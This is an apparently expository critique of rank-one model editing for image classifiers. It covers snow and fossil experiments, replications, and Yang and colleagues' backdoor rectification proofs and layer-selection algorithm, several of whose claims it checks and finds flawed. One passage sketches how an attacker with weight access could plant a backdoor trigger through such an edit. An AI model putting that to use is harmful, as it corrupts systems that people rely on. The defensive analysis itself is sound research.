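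To measure the fault, they searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for seven classes "on snow": racing cars, army tanks, fire engines, car wheels, traffic lights, school buses and motor scooters. They found about 20 usable pictures of each class except traffic lights, for which they found nine. They made the exemplar from a different class by taking an ImageNet picture of a police van, marking the road by hand and replacing it with a snow texture. The edit then mapped the snowy road to the ordinary road.

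Editing with this one artificial picture improved accuracy on real photographs in several of the seven classes, none of which was the class in the exemplar. Neither local nor global fine-tuning on the same picture helped. Santurkar and colleagues took the settings from their larger synthetic test rather than tuning them on the snow or iPod photographs, which reduces the risk that they fitted the method to a handful of pictures.

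An edit that makes a network treat snow as road could harm classes for which snow is good evidence, such as skis. Santurkar and colleagues checked this on the 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow. The edit lowered accuracy from 92.27% to 91.05%, a difference of three images. They concluded that the edit did not affect the classifier disproportionately, which seems fair for snow scenes as a group. But a net loss of three could also arise if the edit caused ten new errors and corrected seven old ones, and 246 images spread over many classes are too few to reveal serious damage to one class that depends on snow.

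### A larger, synthetic test

About 130 photographs of vehicles cannot show whether such edits work in general, so Santurkar and colleagues built a pipeline that makes test cases from existing datasets. A segmentation network, which labels the regions of a picture, finds images that contain a given concept, such as grass, the sea or a wheel. A style-transfer network then repaints the region showing that concept with a texture from another picture. Repainting roads as snow, for example, recreates the snow problem throughout ImageNet. The editing experiments used eight styles, including snow, gravel, wood and graffiti.

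They kept a concept only if it appeared in at least 20% of the test images of at least three classes and repainting it lowered accuracy on those images by at least 15%. They also looked through the results and excluded cases in which the concept overlapped heavily with the object being classified. Even a person may be unable to tell that a dog repainted as wood is a poodle, so a network that gets it wrong has no faulty rule to correct.

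The tests covered four networks: VGG16 and ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and VGG16 and ResNet-18 trained on Places, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene. For each combination of concept and style, the exemplar pairs, usually three or ten, came from one randomly chosen class, called the target class. Of the remaining repainted images, 30% were used to choose the settings, including which layer to edit, and the other 70% were used for testing. A separate test used textures that did not appear in the exemplars, such as a different kind of wood.

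Their measure counts only images that the network had classified correctly before the repainting. If $N_{\text{pre}}$ of these are wrong after the repainting but before the edit, and $N_{\text{post}}$ are wrong after the edit, then

$$\text{errors corrected} = \frac{N_{\text{pre}} - N_{\text{post}}}{N_{\text{pre}}} \times 100\%.$$

Suppose a network recognises 200 vehicles with ordinary wheels but gets 50 of them wrong when the wheels are wooden. An edit that reduces the 50 errors to 35 corrects 30% of them, but raises accuracy on the wooden-wheeled vehicles by only 7.5 points, from 75% to 82.5%. The percentage of errors corrected is a net figure, so an edit that corrected 20 errors and caused five new ones would also score 30%, and an edit that caused more errors than it corrected would have a negative score.

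Santurkar and colleagues considered only settings that lowered overall accuracy by at most 0.25 percentage points, because a repair could otherwise score well on this measure while making the classifier much less accurate on other images. If no setting met this limit, they left the network unedited.

Editing and fine-tuning both corrected a good share of the errors on the target class, even with new textures. On the other classes, editing with only three exemplars often reduced errors by more than 20 percentage points, and the benefit extended to new textures. Fine-tuning typically caused more errors on those classes than it corrected. Fine-tuning with more exemplars or allowing a larger loss of overall accuracy did not solve this problem and often made it worse.

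One of their illustrations shows detail that is lost in the averages. The task was to make VGG16 correctly classify images in which grass had been repainted as snow, and the exemplars all showed English springer spaniels.

| Effect on repainted test images | Rank-one edit | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Error corrected | 32.89% | 3.12% |
| No change | 59.87% | 85.63% |
| New error | 7.24% | 11.25% |

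The edit stopped the network from classifying a croquet ball as an acorn, for instance, but it also made the network classify a unicycle as a mountain bike. The edit was clearly the better repair, but it introduced more than one new error for every five it corrected. These new errors were on images that contained the concept the edit was meant to fix, so a developer would need to check individual classes as well as the net score.

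The limit on lost accuracy could also miss serious damage to snow images. It allows a loss of a quarter of a percentage point, which is 125 of ImageNet's 50,000 test images. Only 246 test images contain snow, so an edit could make the classifier mislabel half of them and still pass. The separate check on snow scenes is therefore better evidence than the general limit that the snow edit was safe.

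### What the rank limit and the mask contribute

Editing differs from fine-tuning in at least two ways. It uses the layer's own activations as its target instead of a label, and it restricts the weight change to rank one. To test whether the restriction matters by itself, Santurkar and colleagues kept the target but let the optimiser change the layer's weights in any direction. These edits corrected significantly fewer errors, on both the target class and the others. They concluded that the restriction is necessary to prevent the network from overfitting to the few exemplars. This fits the dome experiment of Bau and colleagues, in which unrestricted changes to a generator's layer had much larger side effects.

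The method follows Bau and colleagues, who applied their edits only where the concept appeared, by using a mask that limits the set of locations $S$ to the altered concept. Santurkar and colleagues got even better results when they dropped the mask and used every location in the image. They hypothesise that the extra locations have a regularising effect. Outside the wheels, $x$ and $x'$ are the same picture, so the target there is close to what the layer already returns, and including those locations penalises an edit that changes the layer's output there.

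This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. In the formula, a larger $S$ also changes $d$, because $d$ summarises the keys from all the locations in $S$.

One exemplar pair was enough for the snow and iPod edits. In the synthetic test, additional pairs tended to improve editing on all classes, but they helped fine-tuning only on the target class, and less consistently.

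Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Edit at your own risk*, independently repeated the snow and synthetic experiments with VGG16 and a vision transformer, a newer type of network. They removed a different component of the method, the key statistics. Their "direct low-rank editing" keeps the weight change at low rank but lets the optimiser find both vectors of the outer product. They concluded that much of the effectiveness of Santurkar and colleagues' method comes from the rank restriction alone. If so, the theory of associative memory may matter less to the success of these edits than its place in the derivation suggests.

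The theory may still matter for side effects. Brown and colleagues tested edited networks on images with corruptions such as blur, and direct low-rank editing did worse than the other methods when the corrupted images came from the editing task. They report that every editing method they tried reduced robustness, but one of their two measures exaggerates the loss. It compares an edited network's accuracy on corrupted and uncorrupted images from the editing task, and blur would lower accuracy even if the edit had done no harm.

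Their other measure is sounder because it compares the network's accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images before and after the edit. The edits reduced accuracy here too, but the method of Santurkar and colleagues reduced it less than unrestricted training of the same layer towards the same kind of target, at every strength of corruption. This supports the explanation that the rank restriction protects the rest of the network's behaviour.

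This replication has some limitations. Brown and colleagues drew their exemplars from many classes, which made the task easier and left transfer from one class to others untested. Unlike the original method, their code subtracted the average key before computing the key statistics, though they suspected that this made little difference. The outcome of a rank-one edit also varied considerably with the search's random starting point, so they ran each edit about ten times and kept the best result, which a developer who runs the search only once may not match.

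They also found that the strength of an edit is adjustable. As they moved VGG16's weights from their original values toward the edited ones, accuracy on the snow photographs generally rose while accuracy on ImageNet fell. A fraction of a rank-one change still has rank one, so a developer can apply half an edit if the whole one lowers ImageNet accuracy too much.

### Fossils

In 2023, Panigrahi, Manzuk and colleagues applied the method to a problem with few annotated images in *Improving Data-Efficient Fossil Segmentation via Model Editing*. They wanted to build three-dimensional models of archaeocyathids, extinct reef-building sponges, from more than 3,000 images of successive slices through a rock. A person needs about two hours to outline the fossils in one image, and they had ten annotated images. They used six to train Mask R-CNN, a network that outlines each object in a picture, and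 kept four for evaluation.

The network often misclassified another fossil, calcimicrobe, as archaeocyathids. Panigrahi and colleagues noticed that it did much better on its training images when they painted everything except the archaeocyathids the colour of the surrounding red mud. They then used one training image and its painted version as the exemplar pair, taking the keys from the original and the values from the painted version so that the network would treat the other fossils as mud.

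The best edit raised precision, the share of outlined pixels that belonged to an archaeocyathid, from 0.86 to 0.91. But recall, the share of archaeocyathid pixels that the network found, fell from 0.75 to 0.63. Panigrahi and colleagues accepted this because stray pixels from other fossils would distort their measurements more than missing a few specimens would. For most other purposes, the loss in recall would outweigh the gain in precision. The two kinds of fossil look alike, so their keys probably point in similar directions, and an edit that suppresses one would then also weaken the other.

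A second set of edits failed. The network outlined archaeocyathids with a porous texture better than those filled with mud. Pasting the porous texture over all the archaeocyathids in the training images raised recall on those images from 0.77 to 0.87. But when Panigrahi and colleagues edited the network to treat the original archaeocyathids like the porous ones, none of the six edits improved precision or recall on the evaluation images. They suggest that the visual contrast between the two versions was too weak. A developer therefore can't assume that an edit will help a network just because the image change it imitates does.

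Editing with several images in sequence brought no clear benefit either. The network usually performed about as well as it would have with only the last edit. For example, editing with images A, B and C in turn gave the same scores as editing with C alone. Each new edit seems to have largely replaced the one before it, which would be a problem for anyone who wanted to correct several faults in succession.

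### Finding the fault first

In all of these edits, a person already knew what was wrong before making the edit. Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires manual work and expertise, and that the developer has to decide which concept to edit and judge what the consequences will be. They note that the snow edit may be a mistake if a dataset contains classes that nobody could recognise without the snow.

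Their pipeline can help find candidates for editing. When they repainted grass, VGG16's accuracy on croquet balls fell by 25%, while its accuracy on collies did not change. They also found that the network relied on dresses to recognise bridegrooms and on people to recognise tench, a kind of fish. But the pipeline can only test concepts that the segmentation network can label, so it would not find a planted trigger that nobody had thought to include among them.

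Kim and Do criticise earlier methods for classifiers, including that of Santurkar and colleagues, for relying on object masks and for changing the network's representations one image at a time. The complaint about masks is only partly fair. Altering an object in an image usually requires locating it first, but Santurkar and colleagues' edit worked better without a mask. Editing with a single image also changed the network's behaviour on many others, though each new cue needs its own image pair. Kim and Do instead edit with "class vectors", which record how the average representation of a class shifted during fine-tuning. This changes the network's rule for a whole class, whereas a rank-one edit changes its response to a cue in any class.

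Santurkar and colleagues also warn that direct control over a network's rules would make it easier to insert faults, for instance by changing how the network treats a particular group of people. Brown and colleagues mention backdoor triggers as another possible abuse. An attacker with access to the weights could take the keys from a picture with a sticker and the values from a picture of the attacker's chosen class. One edit took little more than a minute on the hardware Santurkar and colleagues used.

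## Why might correcting a learned shortcut be easier than teaching something new?

The snow edit prepared a network for scenes that were rare in its training data. A backdoored network, by contrast, was exposed to its trigger many times in training and learned to respond to it. Yang and colleagues argue that this makes the backdoor easier to edit. They call their use of the method rectification and contrast it with domain adaptation, which prepares a network for images unlike those it trained on. They classify the edits of Santurkar and colleagues as domain adaptation.

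Their argument starts from the fact that the network can already produce the response the edit aims for. In one of their examples, a network correctly classifies a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, but classifies it as a tench when the trigger is present. For the plain photograph, every layer produces activations that lead to the right answer. The edit only has to make one layer respond to the triggered photograph as it does to the plain one, because the later layers can already turn that response into "agama".

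The trigger's presence in the training data should also help. Poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images puts the logo in about 500 of them, which gives the network plenty of examples from which to learn a consistent response. If the logo produces nearly the same key in every picture, one pair of images is enough to find that key. Snow may produce a different key in each photograph, because little in the network's training encouraged it to treat all snowy roads alike.

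### The formal claims

Yang and colleagues state the supposed drawbacks of domain adaptation as two lemmas and the advantages of rectification as two propositions. Lemma 1 and Proposition 4.1 concern the span of the stored keys, which is the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding the keys. Lemma 2 and Proposition 4.2 concern the number of images a developer needs.

Lemma 1 (out-of-span residual). Let $K$ contain the stored keys, with $C = KK^\top$. If $k^*$ is not in the span of $K$, it splits into a part $\hat{k}$ inside the span and a residual $r$ at right angles to it. The edit direction then has a component outside the span:

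$$C^{-1}k^* = C^{-1}\hat{k} + C^{-1}r.$$

Yang and colleagues conclude that the edit cannot fully separate $k^*$ from the stored keys, so it disrupts what the layer has learned and makes the network less accurate.

Lemma 2 (sample complexity). Suppose a developer adapts the network with a set $\mathcal{X}$ of $m$ images from a new distribution, whose variability is $\delta$. Assume that the expected error for a new image $x^*$ satisfies

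$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{X}}\,\lVert f(x^*; W_{\mathcal{X}}) - k^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{\delta}{m}.$$

To keep this error below $\varepsilon^2$, the lemma states, the developer needs $m \ge \delta/\varepsilon^2$ images.

By Proposition 4.1 (rectifiability), if the network was trained on both clean and corrupted images, and $K = [k_1, \ldots, k^*]$ collects all the resulting keys, then $k^*$ is in the span of $K$ and the residual $r$ is zero.

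By Proposition 4.2 (span-aligned control), if the training set $\mathcal{X}$ includes both the clean image $x$ and its corrupted version $\tilde{x}$, then $\lVert k^* - f(x^*; W_D) \rVert$ approaches zero as the training error does, even if $\mathcal{X}$ is small.

In an earlier preprint, *Dynamic Model Editing for Efficient Correction*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues made the same case less carefully. Their Lemma 1 covered any $k^*$ that was not one of the stored keys, but a key can be absent from $K$ and still lie in its span, as $(2, 0)$ does when $K$ contains only $(1, 0)$. In Lemma 2, they claimed only that the error approaches zero when $\mathcal{X}$ is large. Instead of the propositions, they included a paragraph entitled "Sidestepping the Challenges", in which they asserted that training on both versions of an image puts $k^*$ into $K$. The 2026 paper corrected the condition in Lemma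 1 but added a step to the proof that undermines the lemma.

Neither paper includes the checks below. They use only the algebra of the edit, and a reader can repeat them by hand.

### A residual does not disturb the stored keys

If $k^*$ is outside the span of $K$, the stored keys do not fill the whole space, so $C$ has no inverse and $C^{-1}k^*$ is undefined. The proof of Lemma 1 deals with this by adding a ridge term, a small multiple $\lambda$ of the identity matrix. Since $r$ is at right angles to every stored key, $Cr = 0$ and

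$$(C + \lambda I)^{-1} r = \frac{r}{\lambda}.$$

The term $r/\lambda$ becomes very large as $\lambda$ shrinks, but it doesn't affect the output for any stored key $k_i$. An edit with direction $d$ changes that output by $\Lambda\,(d^\top k_i)$. The residual's contribution to $d^\top k_i$ is $r^\top k_i/\lambda$, which is exactly zero because $r^\top k_i = 0$.

The two-dimensional example makes this concrete. Keep the three clean keys $(1, 0)$ but leave out the triggered key $(1, 1)$, so that $k^* = (1, 1)$ is outside the span and $r = (0, 1)$. Then

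$$C + \lambda I = \begin{pmatrix} 3+\lambda & 0 \\ 0 & \lambda \end{pmatrix}, \qquad d = \left(\frac{1}{3+\lambda},\ \frac{1}{\lambda}\right).$$

The share of the correction that the clean key receives is

$$s(1,0) = \frac{\dfrac{1}{3+\lambda}}{\dfrac{1}{3+\lambda} + \dfrac{1}{\lambda}} = \frac{\lambda}{3 + 2\lambda}.$$

This share is about 3% with $\lambda = 0.1$ and about 0.03% with $\lambda = 0.001$, and it approaches zero as $\lambda$ does. The ridge term causes this small amount of damage, but the triggered key still maps exactly to its target. If $\lambda$ is very large, the ridge term dominates $C$ and the share approaches one half, the same damage the identity matrix caused in the original example.

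Adding $k^*$ to the stored keys, as Proposition 4.1 does, changes nothing. Write $A = C + \lambda I$ and $q = k^{*\top}A^{-1}k^*$. Then

$$(A + k^*k^{*\top})^{-1}k^* = \frac{A^{-1}k^*}{1+q}.$$

The edit direction becomes shorter but still points the same way, and $\Lambda$ grows by the same factor, so the edited matrix is identical. In the example, the clean key's share is $\lambda/(3+2\lambda)$ whether or not $K$ contains the triggered key.

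Other work on editing treats keys outside the span as the easy case. Bau and colleagues note that a matrix can store a new value without error if its key is orthogonal to all the previous ones. *AlphaEdit* (2024), a method for changing facts in language models, similarly restricts each weight change $\Delta$ to the null space of the keys $K_0$ that it should preserve, so $\Delta K_0 = 0$ and the outputs for those keys stay the same. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes how this restriction weakens the edit, particularly when $k^*$ has a large component in the directions that existing keys occupy most densely.

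A key is therefore difficult to correct when it lies in the span of the keys that the developer wants to preserve. In the version of the example with a legitimate feature $(0, 1)$, the triggered key was the sum of two ordinary keys, so no linear edit could correct it without changing the layer's output for at least one of them. That triggered key still satisfied Proposition 4.1 because it was one of the stored keys. The proposition is true because of how it defines $K$, but it does not imply that an edit preserves what the layer has learned.

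### Real layers rarely have an exact null space

Lemma 1 can apply only if $C$ does not have full rank, meaning that the stored keys do not span the key space. This is unlikely in the experiments of Santurkar and colleagues, who computed $C$ from the whole test set. With 50,000 ImageNet images and a 14 × 14 grid of locations, a layer has 9.8 million keys. If the layer has 512 input channels, any 512 linearly independent keys are enough to give $C$ full rank. Every possible key, including those from snowy roads, is then in the span, and the distinction between rectification and domain adaptation in Lemma 1 and Proposition 4.1 disappears.

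There are exceptions, such as a channel that stays at zero for every ordinary image. If only the trigger activated that channel, an edit could remove the trigger's signal there without changing the outputs for the recorded keys, so this exception would also make the edit easier.

The same issue arises in continual learning, where a network learns a series of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) calls it unrealistic to expect an exact null space and notes that earlier methods use an approximate one. *Learning in the Null Space* (2026) builds the approximation for linear and convolutional layers from the directions in which past inputs varied least. For a classifier, too, it is useful to ask how strongly ordinary keys occupy the direction of $k^*$, which $k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*$ measures on a continuous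 scale. The snow edit, which Yang and colleagues would count as domain adaptation, reduced accuracy on ImageNet's snowy pictures only slightly, so a cue from outside the usual training conditions can be edited without losing much accuracy.

The proof of Lemma 1 seems to assume a much smaller $K$. It uses the inverse of $K^\top K$, which exists only if the keys are linearly independent, and a layer cannot have more independent keys than input channels. The running-time estimate in the preprint by Yang and colleagues also assumes a small number of keys, on the grounds that the method uses few cleansed images.

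Computing $C$ from so few images would create a real danger, though not the one in the lemma. A single image with a 14 × 14 grid supplies at most 196 keys, which leaves at least 316 of 512 directions unrecorded. The residual is at right angles to the recorded keys, but other ordinary keys may point along it. Suppose that $(0, 1)$ is a legitimate key in the two-dimensional example but the sample contains only $(1, 0)$. Its share of the correction is

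$$s(0,1) = \frac{3+\lambda}{3+2\lambda},$$

which approaches 1 as $\lambda$ shrinks, so the edit erases the legitimate feature. Adding $k^*$ to $K$ does not help here either. The developer needs a sample that represents the ordinary images the network will meet.

The same limit applies to stronger guarantees. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) describes AlphaEdit's central theoretical claim as being that edits provably leave preserved knowledge unaffected, but notes that the method computes its null space once, from a fixed sample. The guarantee cannot cover knowledge whose keys are missing from that sample. *FisherEdit* (2026) tests whether the projection, the regularisation strength or the cut-off for "unoccupied" directions explains how well AlphaEdit preserves other knowledge in practice.

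### How many images an edit needs

Lemma 2 presents a sufficient number of images as a necessary one. It assumes that the error with $m$ images is *at most* $\delta/m$, so if $\delta = 100$ and the permitted error is 1, then 100 images are enough. But a network whose error fell to zero after one image would satisfy the same bound. Yang and colleagues are right that the sample size is necessary to ensure a small error "via this bound", but fewer images might still be enough. To show that a developer needs 100 images, they would have to prove that the error stays *above* the permitted level with fewer.

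In a rank-one edit, the developer also doesn't have to estimate the key $k^*$ for the altered image, because it is recorded directly from that image. Other images with the same cue may or may not produce similar keys, depending on the cue and the layer. More images may well help when the cue varies, but the snow edit improved accuracy on real photographs after a single artificial example.

### What training on the cue guarantees

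The proof of Proposition 4.2 assumes that the training loss includes the term

$$\tfrac12\,\lVert k^* - f(x^*; W_D) \rVert^2.$$

If the total loss approaches zero and no part of it can be negative, this term must approach zero too. But an ordinary classifier's loss has no such term. It compares the predicted probabilities with the labels and doesn't set targets for the activations inside the network. Yang and colleagues report a conventional training schedule for their backdoored ResNet-18 networks, with 90 passes through ImageNet or 100 through CIFAR-10.

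A backdoored network is even trained to misclassify images that contain the trigger. The triggered agama is labeled "tench" in the training data, so reducing the training error makes the network more confident in the wrong answer. If training had already given the triggered image the same activations as the plain one, there would be no backdoor to repair.

The skin photographs do not meet the proposition's condition. Yang and colleagues made the cleansed copies by hand to repair the network, so it had not trained on those pairs. Their edit still reduced the spurious gap, which suggests that paired training is not essential.

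The informal idea behind the proposition may still be right. A network trained on hundreds of images with the same logo and label probably represents the logo in a consistent and distinctive way. A developer could test this by collecting keys from many triggered images and checking whether they point in similar directions after whitening. For natural cues such as grass, however, frequent exposure may make the repair harder, because the network has also learned legitimate uses for the cue, and those uses occupy the directions that the edit needs to change.

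### What a known target is worth

The strongest part of the argument is that the cleansed image supplies a value $v^*$ that the layer can produce and the later layers can already use. An invented target might have neither property. For instance, it could contain negative numbers, which a layer ending in a ReLU cannot output.

Teaching a language model a new fact takes more work than correcting a classifier's shortcut because no existing input makes the model produce the right activations for a fact it has not learned. Meng and colleagues therefore have to search for a $v^*$ that leads to the desired answer, with a penalty to keep the search from changing the model's general understanding of the subject. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also searches for its target, and averages over prompts with random opening words so that the target works in different contexts.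 If a classifier's cue is known, a developer can find $v^*$ just by running the cleansed image through the network once.

Rectification shares this advantage with some other edits. Santurkar and colleagues, for example, took their target values from the network's existing response to an ordinary road or wheel. The advantage is missing when a classifier must learn something for which it has no correct response to copy, such as a new class. In rectification, the target is also only as good as the network's response to the cleansed image. The unedited network was only 61.5% accurate on the clean test set of skin photographs, so a target from a randomly chosen clean image could easily lead to the wrong diagnosis.

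An edit with a good target for one image may still have side effects on others, and Yang and colleagues do not rely on their propositions to rule these out. They measure overall accuracy after each round of editing and discard the round if the total drop exceeds a set limit. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet the limit is 3% for backdoors and 7% for spurious cues, and on the skin photographs it is 5%. The cleansed image provides a target at every layer, and a developer can measure accuracy in the same way after editing any of them.

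## Which layer should be edited, and how is it found?

A developer also has to choose which layer to edit. The two central papers compared layers and reached different conclusions.

Santurkar and colleagues edited VGG16 at several depths. They used ten exemplar pairs for each edit, and the new textures were snow and graffiti. On average, edits to later layers corrected more errors, both in the target class and in other classes. They used the last layer for the snow and iPod edits. In the larger synthetic test, they chose from four layers of VGG16 and three of each ResNet. They left out the earlier layers because both editing and fine-tuning had done worse there in initial trials.

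Yang and colleagues edited eight layers of ResNet-18 separately, starting from the same faulty network each time. They did this for backdoors and spurious cues, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and measured how much of the confidence due to the cue remained after each edit. The best layer and the ranking of the others varied with the dataset and the fault.

These results are compatible. Santurkar and colleagues averaged over many concepts, and the best layer for a particular fault can differ from the average trend. The cues also differ. A network may need many layers to represent varied snow scenes similarly, whereas an early layer may already respond consistently to a pasted logo. Neither paper tested this explanation.

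The choice of layer matters because real rank-one edits are imperfect. A perfect edit would restore the clean prediction at any layer that no skip connection bypasses. A good layer to edit is one where the cue produces similar keys in every image and those keys are unlike the keys of ordinary features.

### From a small edit to a score

Yang and colleagues look for the layer where a small edit would do most to close the gap between the predictions for the two images. Let $\Delta$ be this gap, and let $W^{(l)}(\eta)$ be the network's weights after a fraction $\eta$ of a rank-one edit to layer $l$. For small $\eta$,

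$$\Delta\big(W^{(l)}(\eta)\big) = \Delta(W) - \eta\,G_l + o(\eta).$$

The first-order decrease coefficient $G_l$ is the rate at which the gap begins to shrink, and $o(\eta)$ is an error that becomes negligible compared with $\eta$ as $\eta$ approaches zero. Suppose the gap is 0.80 and $\eta = 0.01$. Editing a layer with $G_l = 2$ lowers the gap to about 0.78, while editing a layer with $G_l = 0.5$ lowers it to about 0.795. A real edit takes many steps, so its final effect can differ from what the initial rate suggests.

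To estimate $G_l$ without editing every layer, they use Integrated Gradients, a method that divides a change in a network's output among the features that contributed to it. The method starts from a reference image $x'$, often a black one, and moves in a straight line to the actual image $x$. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, write the attribution of pixel $i$ as

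$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

A pixel's attribution is its total change from $x'$ to $x$, multiplied by the average gradient along the line between them. The attributions of all the pixels add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

Yang and colleagues use the corrupted image $\tilde{x}$ as the reference and the cleansed image $x$ as the endpoint, so the logo gradually fades out along the line. They then replace pixels with the output features of layer $l$:

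$$M^l_i = \big(f_l(x)_i - f_l(\tilde{x})_i\big)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\hat{x})}{\partial f_l(\hat{x})_i}\,d\alpha, \qquad \hat{x} = \tilde{x} + \alpha(x - \tilde{x}).$$

Their Lemma 3 extends completeness to these features, so $\sum_i M^l_i = f(x) - f(\tilde{x})$ for every layer $l$. The lemma is meant to make attributions comparable across layers with different numbers of features.

The last step combines the attributions with the edit direction $C^{-1}k^*$:

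$$M^{*,l} = M^l\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top, \qquad \hat{G}_l = \lVert M^{*,l} \rVert_F, \qquad l^* = \arg\max_l \hat{G}_l.$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The method edits the layer with the highest score.

### Lemma 3 is only approximately true

Completeness holds for pixels because each pixel changes at a constant rate along the line, but a feature inside the network may change unevenly. It might stay at zero until the logo has half faded and then rise quickly. The formula for $M^l_i$ averages the gradient over the whole path, including the part where the feature does not change.

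An example with a single feature shows the error. Let the feature be $h = \max(0,\, 2\alpha - 1)$ and the network's output be $f = \min(h,\, 0.2)$. From the corrupted image ($\alpha = 0$) to the cleansed one ($\alpha = 1$), the feature rises by 1 and the output by 0.2. The gradient of $f$ with respect to $h$ is 1 until $\alpha = 0.6$ and 0 afterwards, so its average over $\alpha$ is 0.6. The formula gives $M = 1 \times 0.6 = 0.6$, three times the actual change in the output.

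Dhamdhere and colleagues had already solved this problem with a measure they call conductance. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that it can be written as

$$\mathrm{Cond}^l_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\hat{x})}{\partial f_l(\hat{x})_i}\,\frac{d f_l(\hat{x})_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

Conductance weights the gradient at each point by how fast the feature is changing there. In the example, the feature changes at a rate of 2 from $\alpha = 0.5$ onwards, but the gradient is zero after $\alpha = 0.6$. The conductance is therefore $2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$, which is correct.

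Yang and colleagues' formula equals conductance if every feature changes at a constant rate or if the gradient stays constant. The first condition holds for the output of a network's first convolution before the ReLU. The second holds for the output of a ResNet's last block, because the network computes class scores from it only by averaging over locations and applying a linear layer. In the layers between, neither condition generally holds, so the error can vary from layer to layer. This weakens the comparison that the lemma is supposed to justify.

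The error may still be small in practice. Shrikumar and colleagues tested a cruder shortcut, which uses the gradient at just one image, on a small network for handwritten digits. They reset a tenth of the neurons in a layer to their reference values and checked how well the attributions predicted the change in the output. The shortcut's average error was 457.3 in the first convolutional layer and 255.3 in the second, compared with 457.9 and 255.5 for conductance with ten steps. They warn against assuming that the two methods would agree this closely elsewhere.

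Skip connections cause a separate problem. To attribute an output to one layer, *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) splits the network into two parts, $F(x) = G(H(x))$, where $H$ ends at that layer and $G$ receives only the layer's output. A layer inside a residual block does not allow this split, because later layers also receive the block's input through the skip connection. For example, if a block returns $k + Wk$, where $W$ is the identity, and the rest of the network is linear, the layer accounts for only half of the change in the output. Lemma 3 does not exclude such layers, but even conductance would sum to only half of the change here.

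Counting the skip connection as part of the layer's output, as Santurkar and colleagues do when they edit, avoids this problem. Yang and colleagues tested eight layers of ResNet-18 and 16 of ResNet-34, the same as the number of residual blocks in each network. If they chose one layer per block and measured its output after the skip connection, they also avoided the problem.

They also approximate the integral with only two steps, at $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$. The gradients therefore come from an image with a half-faded cue and from the cleansed image, but not from the corrupted image. In the single-feature example, two steps give 0.5 instead of 0.6. Switching to conductance would not help without more steps, since the same two points give a conductance of zero. More steps would add little computation, because each needs only one forward and one backward pass for one pair of images.

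### What the score measures

Even if Lemma 3 were exact, it could not identify the best layer. A full edit changes the layer's output by $v^* - Wk^*$. To first order, the prediction changes by the sum, over all features, of each feature's change times the prediction's gradient with respect to that feature. This is essentially the sum of the attributions, which by Lemma 3 is the same at every layer. The ranking of layers must therefore come from the norm and the edit direction.

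The Frobenius norm of an outer product is the product of the two vectors' lengths. If all the entries of $M^l$ are put in one column,

$$\hat{G}_l = \lVert M^l \rVert \cdot \lVert C^{-1}k^* \rVert.$$

The score is high when the attributions are large and the edit direction is long. Yang and colleagues call it an attribution-weighted projection onto the edit direction, but unlike a projection, it does not depend on the angle between two vectors.

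The norm also discards the signs of the attributions. Suppose two layers have two features each, with attributions $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(5, -4)$. Both pairs sum to 1, but their norms are 0.71 and 6.40, so the second layer scores nine times as high if the edit directions are equally long. Yang and colleagues present the score as a proxy for the size of $G_l$. The score cannot distinguish a large reduction in the gap from a large negative $G_l$, which would mean that the edit widens the gap.

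The length of $C^{-1}k^*$ depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying all the keys that enter a layer by ten and dividing the layer's weights by ten changes neither the network's predictions nor the effect of a rank-one edit. But $C$ becomes 100 times larger and $C^{-1}k^*$ ten times shorter, so the score falls by a factor of ten. Batch normalisation keeps the scales of different layers similar, but it does not make them equal.

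A layer's score also depends on its number of keys. An early layer with a 56 × 56 grid has 64 times as many keys per image as a late one with a 7 × 7 grid. If $C$ is a sum over keys, as in the definition, this difference alone lowers the scores of early layers. Dividing $C$ by the number of keys would avoid this.

In the appendix, Yang and colleagues give a different formula, $M^* = ZM$, where $Z = C^{-1/2}$ is the whitening matrix. This version does depend on the direction of the attributions, so it can rank the layers differently. It also requires $M$ to have one row per input channel of the layer, whereas the main text defines the attributions for output features. A developer reproducing the method has to choose between the two formulas.

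### The dynamic algorithm

Yang and colleagues could have used the score to choose one layer and edited only that one. But each edit changes the network, so the best layer to edit may change as well. Their dynamic method recalculates the scores after every round. The lines of Algorithm 1 do the following:

1. Set the accuracy loss $\varepsilon^*$ to zero and calculate the prediction gap $\delta^* = f(x) - f(\tilde{x})$.
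2. Repeat the next six lines while the gap exceeds the target $\delta$ and the loss is within the budget $\varepsilon$.
3. Calculate the score of every layer and select the layer with the highest.
4. Apply a rank-one edit to that layer for a fixed number of training passes, which produces a candidate network $f^*$.
5. Measure how much accuracy $f^*$ has lost compared with $f$, using labelled images.
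6. Calculate the prediction gap again, using $f^*$.
7. Check that the accuracy loss is within the budget.
8. If it is, replace $f$ with $f^*$.
9. When the loop ends, return $f$.

The target gap was 0.1% for backdoors and 1% for spurious cues, including the patches in the skin photographs.

As written, line 5 compares the candidate with the current network, which line 8 replaces after every successful round. Three rounds that each lose 2% would therefore all meet a budget of 3%, even though the total loss is 6%. Yang and colleagues describe the budget as an overall limit, so the comparison should be with the original network.

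The sign of the gap is also a problem. A backdoor lowers the network's confidence in the true class, so $f(x) - f(\tilde{x})$ is positive for that class, but a spurious cue raises that confidence and makes the difference negative. The loop would then stop before the first edit, because a negative number is already below the target. Using the absolute difference would solve this.

The algorithm also stops as soon as one edit exceeds the budget, without trying the layer with the second-highest score. It keeps the network from the previous round, so a poor first choice of layer can leave the fault uncorrected.

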